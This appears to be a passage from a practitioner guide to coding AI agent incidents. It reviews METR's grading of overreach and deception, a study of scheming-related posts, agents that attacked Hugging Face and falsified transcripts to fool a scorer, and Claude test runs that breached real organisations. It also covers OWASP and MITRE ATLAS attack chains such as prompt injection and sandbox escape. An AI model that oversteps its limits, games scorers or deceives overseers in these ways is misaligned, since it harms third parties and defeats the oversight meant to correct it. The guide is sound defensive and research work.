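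The model's written reasoning might show which of these explanations is right, but it can mislead because it does not always match the process that produced the action. Logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and longer for policy violations, and that some customers could arrange for no retention. Under the 30-day default, a log from January would be deleted well before a disclosure in June.

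A coder working from public sources should list the plausible causes and mark them as possible. Finding something to change matters more than deciding whether a factor belongs to the system or its context. Ezell and colleagues allow a factor to go in either category, or both, if that helps an investigator find a fix.

### What people could see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents by what the people around the agent could have done about the failure. The causes of a failure do not show this. The sorting produced twelve failure modes. The first five in the table arise while the agent is working, the next four once something has gone wrong, and the last three over longer use. An incident can involve several modes, and the average is about 1.6.

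| Failure mode | Incidents (low / high autonomy) | Example at low autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role: people don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 / 25 | Chatbots claim to be licensed therapists | Cursor's support agent invents a policy that customers take as official |
| Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from or who checked it | 184 / 40 | ChatGPT invents Guardian articles | Amazon creates listings for independent shops without their knowledge |
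| Limited visibility: the user can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 / 19 | Alexa records and sends a private conversation unnoticed | Claude Cowork removes family photographs during a clean-up |
| Insufficient control: the user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 / 36 | An owner can't silence Alexa from his phone | Replit's agent ignores a code freeze |
| Boundary violation: the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 170 / 91 | Snapchat's chatbot denies having a user's location, then uses it | Operator buys eggs when asked to find cheap ones |
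| Failure goes undetected: nobody notices an error before it has further effects | 114 / 38 | Deloitte publishes a report with invented references | A faulty access check from Lovable's agent reaches over 170 apps |
| No timely intervention: people see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 6 / 54 | Apple announces a darts result before the final | A Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's data in about nine seconds |
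| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 25 / 17 | Replika continues sexual advances after users reject them | An OpenClaw agent keeps deleting emails despite stop commands |
| No effective repair: those affected can't undo, correct or remedy the result | 22 / 20 | A false accusation by Copilot returns three days after removal | An agent removes a stranger from a waiting list and can't restore the place |
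| Accumulated behavioural drift: conduct moves away from the agent's role or the user's wishes | 43 / 13 | ChatGPT uses names that users never gave it | Customers talk a vending agent into giving away its stock |
| Overextension of delegated authority: permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 / 28 | Copilot returns code that its owners have since made private | Kiro uses an engineer's inherited access |
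| Unhealthy dependency: people rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once handled | 49 / 5 | A teenager forms an obsessive attachment to a companion chatbot | A driver stops supervising Autopilot |

Every mode occurs in both bands but takes different forms. At low autonomy, a failed repair usually means a false statement keeps coming back. At high autonomy, repair means reversing an action, and the agent may have destroyed something needed to do that, such as a backup. The people affected may also never have used the agent, like the person who lost a place on the waiting list.

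Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form a failure takes but doesn't eliminate that category of failure. This is a good reason to consider all twelve modes in a threat model, even for a cautious design. For example, a payments agent that only drafts transfers can still mislead the clerk about where an account number came from.

The finding is weaker evidence about agents in general. The team developed the categories from a collection in which about two-thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy, and acknowledges that a collection with more autonomous agents might have produced different categories. Some modes also have few cases in one autonomy band. Dependency, for example, has only five at high autonomy. Lower autonomy can still be safer, because the same mode can do much less damage when a person is able to intervene.

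### Testing whether coders agree

Two people can read the same sources and fill in the form differently. AIR's second review does not measure these differences, because the reviewer could see the first person's labels. If a case could reasonably be labeled either way, a reviewer who sees "semi-autonomous" has little reason to change it, even if they would have chosen "fully autonomous" on a blank form. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no agreement statistics.

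Wang and colleagues measured agreement by having two of them independently code 139 incidents, a fifth of the collection. Their kappa was 0.95 for the two autonomy bands, and ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role. These scores are high, but both coders had helped write the definitions and revise them over more than sixteen rounds, so newcomers using the written codebook might agree less often.

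A practitioner can copy the method by having a colleague fill in blank forms for a fifth of the cases, then calculating kappa separately for each field. If a field's kappa is low, the two should compare the passages they relied on. If they read the same passage differently, the field needs a clearer rule. If one of them guessed because the source lacked the information, they should change the entry to "unknown".

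## Grading cases in which agents acted against instructions

The coding form records what an agent did and what permissions it had, but not how seriously it disregarded its instructions. Suppose one payments agent exceeds its spending limit by £5 and tells its user, while another exceeds its limit by the same amount and invents a receipt to hide the overspend. The form would show the same autonomy level, trigger and loss for both, but the second case is far more worrying because the user can no longer trust the agent's reports.

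General databases hold few cases in which agents acted against instructions. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) report in *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, that the AI Incident Database captured only a small fraction of the incidents they found over five months. They attribute this to the database's reliance on news coverage, since journalists have little reason to cover an agent that lied about saving a file. Researchers have therefore built their own collections of incidents and scales for grading them.

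Much of this work concerns loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines this as a hypothetical state in which a system departs from its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the result. The incident databases contain nothing that extreme, but they do record smaller failures that might come before it, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop.

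### METR's collection

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

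| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| System cards (reports on a model's tests) published by Anthropic | 21 |
| METR's own tests of what agents can do | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR grades every incident on overreach and deception. Its *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, and deception as the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. For example, a payments agent that breaks its spending limit and reports doing so would score only on overreach, while one that stays within its limit but invents a bank confirmation would score only on deception.

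The overreach and deception axes each have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks the incidents within each tier, scoring overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a person and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the 44 incidents involve Opus 4.7 itself, so a second grader from another developer would be a useful check.

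Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But that conclusion applies only to known cases, and an agent that successfully hid its conduct would probably not be among them. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

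The collection also cannot show how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own tests and included only those it considered most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the remaining cases are more relevant to ordinary work. Anthropic accounts for a large share of the cases partly because it publishes so much detail. The companies in the wider assessment could withdraw without explanation or redact their private information.

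The collection is most useful for finding the conditions that lead to misconduct. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. A team testing a payments agent should therefore include invoices that the agent cannot pay within its rules, and check whether it reports the problem or looks for a way around the rules.

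METR adds incidents to the page as it finds them, and tentatively plans to repeat the wider assessment in late 2026.

### Incidents that users posted online

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for cases in ordinary use. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what a system's developers or users intend. They count the broader category of "scheming-related" behaviour, which also includes misalignment without concealment, concealment without misalignment, and possible precursors to scheming. They therefore count an agent that openly ignores an order to stop, although it isn't scheming by their definition.

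The team found the incidents in four steps:

1. Software searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI along with scheming or a reaction such as shock, and that included an image or a link to a chat. It collected 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read these posts and their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9. Only 895, or about 1 in 200, scored at least 5.
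4. Software merged posts about the same event, and people checked 14 widely shared cases. This produced 698 incidents.

The score mainly measures the strength of the evidence, although the severity of the conduct also counts towards the highest scores:

| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, and scheming-related behaviour is likelier than a mundane error; but the evidence is partial, the conduct minor, or the source open to some doubt | 516 |
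| 6 | Strong evidence of conduct that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, covert and strategic conduct | 0 |

The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which were not explicitly designed to cause this behavior. This case was fairly public and easy to trace. Most of the other incidents rest on weaker evidence, and almost three-quarters scored only 5.

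Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on the weighted kappa that MIT used for severity, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a small error rate that would matter across the whole set. If the model wrongly passed one in every 1,000 irrelevant posts, it would add about 180 false reports, a fifth of the 895. A practitioner should therefore treat the 698 incidents as leads, begin with the 30 that scored 7 or 8, and read the original post before citing any of them.

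The study also found real damage, including deleted databases and an agent that sent a stranger about $270,000 in cryptocurrency after he asked for a far smaller sum. Most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding or bad judgement could explain the more severe cases, so those cases are not the strongest evidence of scheming.

### What the fivefold rise shows

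The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The team's statistical tests make a chance fluctuation very unlikely. They cannot show whether agents misbehaved more often, because the number of incidents found depends on several things:

incidents found = U × r × p × d

Here U is how often people use AI systems, r is the proportion of uses in which a system misbehaves, p is the chance that a user posts evidence of it, and d is the chance that the search and scoring pick up the post. The study measures only the left side of the equation.

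Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise in incidents with the growth in posts that passed the first screening, which increased 1.7-fold, and in posts expressing a negative reaction to AI, which increased 1.3-fold. If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, there would have been about 111 in the last month. The actual number was 2.9 times that, so a general increase in posting about the subject doesn't explain the whole rise.

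The remaining factor of 2.9 could come from changes in who was posting and what they used. Several agent products came out during the study, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents. If the use of agents tripled and the chance of posting good evidence rose 1.7-fold, incidents would increase 5.1-fold even if agents misbehaved no more often than before. A move from chatbots to coding agents might have this effect without much change in total discussion of AI, because coding agents have more opportunities to break things and their users can easily share a screenshot.

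According to the study, wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting could all have contributed to the rise. The rise is good evidence that more people were encountering this conduct and documenting it on X. A company cannot use it to determine whether its own agent is five times as likely to disobey as it was in October. For that, the company would need to know how many tasks its agent performed as well as how many went wrong.

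### The Hugging Face attack

The best evidence about why agents act against instructions comes from an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs were impossible to break into that way. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

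Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

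The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Many joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for other agents, so wanting to pass doesn't fully explain their behaviour. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain it, but that question was outside the investigation's scope.

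The investigators also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Every example they found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This is somewhat reassuring about motive, but a falsified record would still mislead a person who relied on it.

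These conclusions have important limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information, although METR says that, except where noted, it lost nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model was responsible for about 5% of the activity under investigation. They noticed it adopting the perspective of the agents in the transcripts and suspected that its summaries were too favourable to those agents.

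The causes of the misconduct in training remain unknown. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's fixes would address it, which could take weeks or months. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum copy of the findings, called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

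### The Anthropic and AI Security Institute tests

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Each model had to find a piece of hidden information, and the prompt set no limits on where to look.

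The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | How it interpreted the signs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised that the company was real; in two runs, reasoned that it must still be part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that the setting was staged | Published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems |
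| An internal research model | Eventually concluded that the target was real | Stopped |

Anthropic found "no evidence" that any of the models had pursued a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is reasonable for the Mythos 5 case because the prompt contained false information, though Anthropic still criticises how far the model went. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic concludes that models which recognised a real system continued because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

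The difference between the models is also weak evidence that newer ones behave better. Each model faced a different scenario, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The account comes from Anthropic, the models' developer, which was arranging for METR to review the transcripts independently.

In another set of tests, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access, and some still took actions that nobody had approved, which makes it harder to blame every case on faulty isolation. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that some of the institute's prompts contained mistakes, but also that agents sometimes exceeded their instructions when they could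 have completed the task as intended. Impossible tasks and misleading prompts may make overreach more likely, but removing them would not prevent it entirely.

### The loss-of-control levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, grades the overall state of the evidence. Its scale looks for seven warning signs, or "indicators": scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation), and gradual drift in behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set out these levels:

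| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indicators seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with consistent patterns across different deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
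| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, and harm at scale |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the OpenAI, Anthropic and AI Security Institute incidents at Level 2. It argues that they reached real systems and all involved acquiring resources without authorisation. It also observes that the agents seemed focused on their assigned tasks and had no broader goal.

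Level 2 is a cautious judgement, and the institute's criteria could support other levels. A sceptic could argue for Level 1 because all the agents were taking part in tests, even though the effects spread beyond the tests. One could also argue for Level 4 because the institute found three indicators (resource acquisition, deception and manipulation) in the fake-identities case, and three indicators in one case is among the Level 4 criteria. The summary of the levels doesn't specify whether one criterion is enough or all must apply.

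The choice matters to a government deciding whether to issue a warning, but much less to someone writing a threat entry, because a single level for events at several organisations gives a tester nothing specific to try. The indicators are more useful. For example, a tester could start from the indicator "unauthorised acquisition of resources" and check whether a payments agent whose credentials stop working opens a new account or uses someone else's credentials.

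### One case on four scales

The Mythos 5 case shows how differently these approaches treat the same conduct. In the table, the OECD and Institute for Security and Technology results are published classifications. The other two results come from applying the published rules to Anthropic's account.

| Approach | Result | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Incident, caused by a malfunction | Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems |
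| METR | Probably low overreach, and little or no deception of its users | The model had decided that the setting was staged |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Excluded | The conduct occurred in a test |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Level 2, together with the other incidents | The conduct reached real systems |

The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all three organisations in one entry and attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. Someone relying on that entry might fix the network settings and overlook how the models behaved. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's exclusion makes sense for a study of everyday use but would remove some of the best-documented cases from a threat model.

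METR's result depends on what the model believed. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong, but it then convinced itself that the internet was not real. A grader who accepts that conclusion would give it a low score for overreach, because it did not knowingly leave the exercise, while one who thinks it ignored good evidence might score it higher. Opus 4.7 would probably score higher than Mythos 5 either way, because it recognised that a company was real and carried on.

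These scales therefore cannot be converted into one another. A 7 from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience means the evidence is strong, while a high tier from METR means the conduct would have been hard to catch or stop. Averaging the scores would produce a number with no clear meaning, so a practitioner should keep each score in its own column, with the name of its scale.

### Whether "scheming" reads intent into behaviour

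The word "scheming" suggests that a system has a plan and wants to hide it. Critics object that researchers infer such intent from behaviour that has simpler explanations. Shaffer Shane and colleagues summarise the criticism: many experiments are artificial, collect anecdotes without testing a hypothesis, and encourage a model to play an evil AI. Such experiments can show that a model can behave deceptively when prompted, but not that it tends to do so.

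The study's real-world cases avoid some of these problems because no researcher set them up to produce scheming, but they don't settle the question of intent. For example, xAI's Grok told a user over several months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. The study lists this as strategic deception, but Grok may instead have been producing plausible customer-service language, with each invention making the next more likely. Grok's later admission that it had misled the user is weak evidence of intent, since chatbots often agree with accusations.

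Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model that scored the cases to choose "mundane error" when in doubt, and gave lower scores to cases with an equally plausible innocent explanation. They still accept that the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing a different goal is blurred. They also warn against treating a sentence such as "I should conceal this" as proof of a plan to conceal, because written reasoning can mislead.

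A stronger reply is that safeguards often don't depend on intent. If an agent invents a bank confirmation, the company needs an independent way to confirm payments, whether the agent lied or made a mistake. METR's tiers partly reflect this, because they are based on the oversight needed to catch or stop an agent. However, METR's definition of overreach includes the word "knowingly", so graders still have to judge what an agent knew.

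The objection is a good reason not to describe all 698 incidents as scheming. Many involved no concealment, and the evidence for most was partial, minor or open to some doubt. The objection is much weaker against the findings on Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents worked towards the same end for days after noting that the attack was outside their task, which is hard to explain as a misread instruction. Saying they "knew" the rule means only that they had the information and used it in their reasoning. It doesn't imply feelings or a conscious wish to deceive.

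The right fix depends on whether an agent misunderstood a rule or disregarded it, because clearer wording helps only with misunderstanding. To test this, a team could give its payments agent a £10,000 limit and a £12,000 invoice, and ask it to state the limit before it starts. If the agent states the limit correctly and then pays the invoice in full, it probably did not misunderstand the rule. The team could then repeat the test with an approved way to request more money. If the overpayments stop, the agent was probably breaking the limit because it had no other way to finish the task.

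The agent's final report provides evidence about concealment. If, in run after run, it lists every payment except the one that broke the limit, the omission is probably not random. A practitioner coding a public incident can apply the same reasoning by recording separately whether the agent had the rule, whether it referred to the rule before acting, and whether it later gave a false or incomplete account. "The agent stated the limit, exceeded it and reported a smaller payment" gives a tester much more information than "the agent schemed", and a reader can check each part against the source.

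## Linking cases to the OWASP and MITRE ATLAS catalogues

A description such as "the agent stated the limit, exceeded it and reported a smaller payment" is precise, but other teams will describe the same conduct differently. Catalogues give each kind of threat a shared code, so someone who attaches the right code to a case can find similar cases in other collections and safeguards that others have already worked out.

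The two main public catalogues for agents are OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which has ten broad categories of risk, and MITRE ATLAS, which divides attacks into about a hundred techniques.

### OWASP's ten categories

OWASP (2025) published its list on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Incidents were only one input. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the project, writes in *Agentic Security* that one goal was an "evidence-driven refresh" that combined real incidents and exploits with expert views.

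The evidence is stronger for some categories than for others. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, cites an incident or exploit for six of the ten, including EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, under ASI01 and the Replit deletion under ASI10. It cites none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, which Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate with scenarios. A category's place on the list doesn't show that anyone has documented a real case of it, although the post describes all ten as "not theoretical risks".

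To apply the list to actual records, Kumar and colleagues wrote a rule for each category that states the minimum a source must establish. The table shortens their rules. The payments agent examples are invented, except the one for ASI09, which adapts a scenario from Sotiropoulos.

| Category | Least evidence needed | Example with a payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's instructions or content redirect the agent's aim, decisions or actions | Hidden text in an invoice changes who gets the money |
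| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its granted privileges | It pays the same invoice twice |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone or something abuses credentials, identity, delegation or inherited privileges | It approves its own transfer with a manager's stored login |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A component such as a plug-in, package, model or update is hostile or compromised | A poisoned invoice reader alters account numbers |
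| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Code or commands run by a route that should not have allowed it | Opening an invoice makes the agent run a program |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored information affects later reasoning or tool use | A false account number, saved in May, misdirects a payment in June |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, replays, intercepts or alters a message between agents | A forged message from the invoice-checking agent approves a payment |
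| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A fault spreads beyond its origin to other agents, sessions or workflows | One wrong exchange rate reaches every agent that pays suppliers |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies on deceptive or incorrect output and takes the harmful action | A clerk approves a fraudulent payment because the agent says it passed checks |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope | It invents an invoice and pays it |

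These rules don't always match OWASP's own descriptions. Sotiropoulos describes ASI09 as attackers exploiting users' trust in an agent, whereas Kumar and colleagues also include cases with no attacker, such as a clerk paying the wrong account because the agent made a mistake. Anyone combining codes from several projects should therefore record whose rules produced each code.

### Tactics, techniques and case studies in ATLAS

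MITRE ATLAS describes how attackers target AI systems. It has five kinds of entry, including tactics and techniques, each with its own identifier format. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes a tactic as why an attacker does something and a technique as how they do it.

| Entry | What it describes | Identifier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's goal at one stage | AML.TA and four digits | Exfiltration (getting data out) |
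| Technique | A way of reaching that goal | AML.T and four digits | LLM Prompt Injection |
| Sub-technique | A variation on a technique | The technique's code, a point and three digits | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| Mitigation | A defence against one or more techniques | AML.M and four digits | Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions |
| Case study | An attack or demonstration, divided into techniques | AML.CS and four digits | AML.CS0048, on exposed OpenClaw control panels |

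The ATLAS release of 27 May 2026 has 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). EC-Council, a training company, lists 57 case studies, 35 mitigations and 170 techniques, apparently because it counts sub-techniques as techniques. In September 2025, ATLAS had only 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 33 case studies and 26 mitigations, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

This growth partly reflects an effort to cover agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which banks, software companies and security firms helped MITRE add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases.

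A practitioner should record which catalogue release each mapping uses, because a mapping can go out of date even when no new facts about the case emerge. In September 2025, for example, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and added a technique for sending data out through an agent's tools. Anyone who had mapped EchoLeak that summer would have had to review the mapping. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* provides the whole catalogue as one file, so practitioners can easily keep a copy of the version they used.

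### What the maturity label means

Since September 2025, MITRE has also given techniques a maturity label for the level of evidence behind them:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise (a planned attack by testers) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

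ATLAS's "Realized" label depends on who used the technique, while AIR's "realised harm" depends on whether anyone suffered. If criminals try a technique on a real company and gain nothing, it can count as Realized in ATLAS, but AIR would record no realised harm. AIR does count the researchers' code that ran on 16 users' machines (AIR-2026-0018) as realised harm, but that test would probably only make the technique Demonstrated in ATLAS, because no threat actor was involved.

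The label also applies to the technique rather than the individual case. One criminal attack anywhere can make a technique Realized, and every later demonstration of it carries the same label. A practitioner who copies "Realized" into a threat entry should therefore find the attack that justifies it and check whether the target resembled their own system.

### From four OpenClaw events to places to defend

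MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) shows how to use individual events to set defensive priorities. OpenClaw is an open-source framework for agents that can act on a user's computer and accounts without continuous oversight. MITRE published the investigation on 9 February 2026, six days after the last of the four events it covers.

| Date | Case study | What researchers found or showed |
|---|---|---|
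| 25 January | AML.CS0048 | Hundreds of control panels were open to the internet, which exposed stored credentials and let outsiders direct the agents |
| 26 January | AML.CS0049 | A "skill", or downloadable add-on, could contain a hidden prompt that ran code on the user's system |
| 1 February | AML.CS0050 | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer |
| 3 February | AML.CS0051 | A web page with hidden instructions could place an agent under lasting remote control |

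MITRE first divided each event into actions and matched each action to a technique. In the one-click attack, for example, the user opens a link, which corresponds to "User Execution: Malicious Link". The attack then changes the agent's settings so that the agent no longer asks for confirmation, which is "Modify AI Agent Configuration". Finally, it breaks out of the restricted environment in which the agent runs, which is "Escape to Host". Each technique belongs to a tactic, in this case Execution, Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation.

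MITRE then drew the paths on a single graph and looked for techniques they shared, which Sundar (2026) calls "chokepoint techniques" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. They included direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. Fixing the flaw behind the malicious link would close one path, but preventing outsiders from changing the agent's configuration would obstruct every path that depends on such a change.

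The last step was to match techniques with mitigations. Against prompt injection, MITRE lists guardrails, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and restrictions on the tools an agent can use when it handles untrusted data. For changes to the agent's configuration, one of the most common techniques, it lists the mitigation as "Still Under Investigation".

A team with a payments agent could still draw two tests from this work. It could put instructions in an invoice and check that they cannot start a transfer. It could also ask the agent to raise its own spending limit, which should fail if the limit is stored where the agent's account cannot change it.

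The investigation is a good example of the method but weak evidence about which attacks are most likely. The four cases came from security researchers over ten days and concern a single product, so the common techniques partly reflect what those researchers chose to try. MITRE suggests using maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, but this is a rough guide at best because the label shows that something has happened at least once, not how often.

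Two of the report's figures also need careful interpretation. MITRE says it discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but also that all the techniques had already been demonstrated or realised elsewhere, so they seem to have been new to the catalogue but not necessarily to attackers. The poisoned skill was downloaded over 4,000 times in an hour, but the researchers had exploited flaws in the download site to make the skill look trustworthy, so a coder shouldn't count each download as a victim.

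### AIR's crosswalk to OWASP

MITRE mapped four cases by hand. Kumar and colleagues had 487 to map, so they wrote a crosswalk, a table of rules that translates AIR's fields into OWASP's categories. The rules use structured fields, such as the trigger, where possible, and use titles or notes only for evidence those fields don't capture. AIR stores the reason for every code and whether the code came from a curator or a rule.

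| Result | Records |
|---|---|
| Mapped, keeping at least one code a curator had already assigned | 271 |
| Mapped by rule alone | 175 |
| Mapped by an explicit override, with a reason | 5 |
| **Total mapped** | **451** |
| Out of scope, mostly physical systems that misjudged their surroundings or route | 36 |

The 451 mapped records have 964 codes in total, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 records have more than one. Multiple codes are reasonable because one attack often involves several mechanisms. Under AIR's rules, the web page that put an OpenClaw agent under remote control would qualify for at least three codes. Its hidden instructions redirected the agent (ASI01), the agent ran a script it should not have been able to run (ASI05), and the script planted instructions that affected later sessions (ASI06).

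The first code on each record is its primary one. Someone looking for memory poisoning would miss that case if they filtered by the primary code alone, so it is better to search all the codes.

Every record within OWASP's scope has a code, but some of the codes may be wrong. For 175 records, or 39% of those mapped, the rules assigned an OWASP category where no person had already done so. A practitioner who plans to rely on one of these records should compare its supporting quotation with the minimum evidence in the table of categories.

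The same caution applies to much larger collections. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index with more than 7,000 entries, links every entry to both OWASP lists and to ATLAS. These links are convenient for finding leads, but some incidents don't belong in a given catalogue, so an index that maps everything may include forced matches. AIR's "out of scope" label is more informative than a poor match.

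### Why the totals cannot rank threats

Kumar and colleagues warn against counting the codes and testing for the most common category first, partly because the categories overlap. The OpenClaw web page was a single demonstration, but it would add one to each of three totals.

The totals also depend on how the rules are worded. If a rule assigns ASI04 to every case involving a plug-in, and the curators then tighten it to require a compromised plug-in, the ASI04 total could fall by dozens with no change in the incidents. Broad categories also match more cases. ASI10 covers almost any harmful conduct outside an agent's authorised scope, while ASI07 requires interference with a message between agents.

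Counting researchers' demonstrations together with real losses can mislead. Suppose 150 records carry ASI01, of which 140 are demonstrations and ten involved real losses, while 30 records carry ASI02, of which 25 involved real losses. ASI01 would rank far ahead by total records but behind ASI02 by documented losses. Neither ranking shows which is more likely to affect a particular company, because the records don't include the tasks that agents completed safely.

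OWASP doesn't rank risks by incident counts alone. In August 2026 it published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on language models in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running, although OWASP noted that raw incident numbers would have produced a different result. The incident count alone can't show whether practitioners know about attacks that never became public or are giving too much weight to a much-discussed threat.

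The number of techniques in a single case is no better as a measure of danger. Anthropic researchers mapped a year of real misuse onto MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. Their findings, reported in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), challenge the assumption that attackers who use a wider range of techniques are more dangerous.

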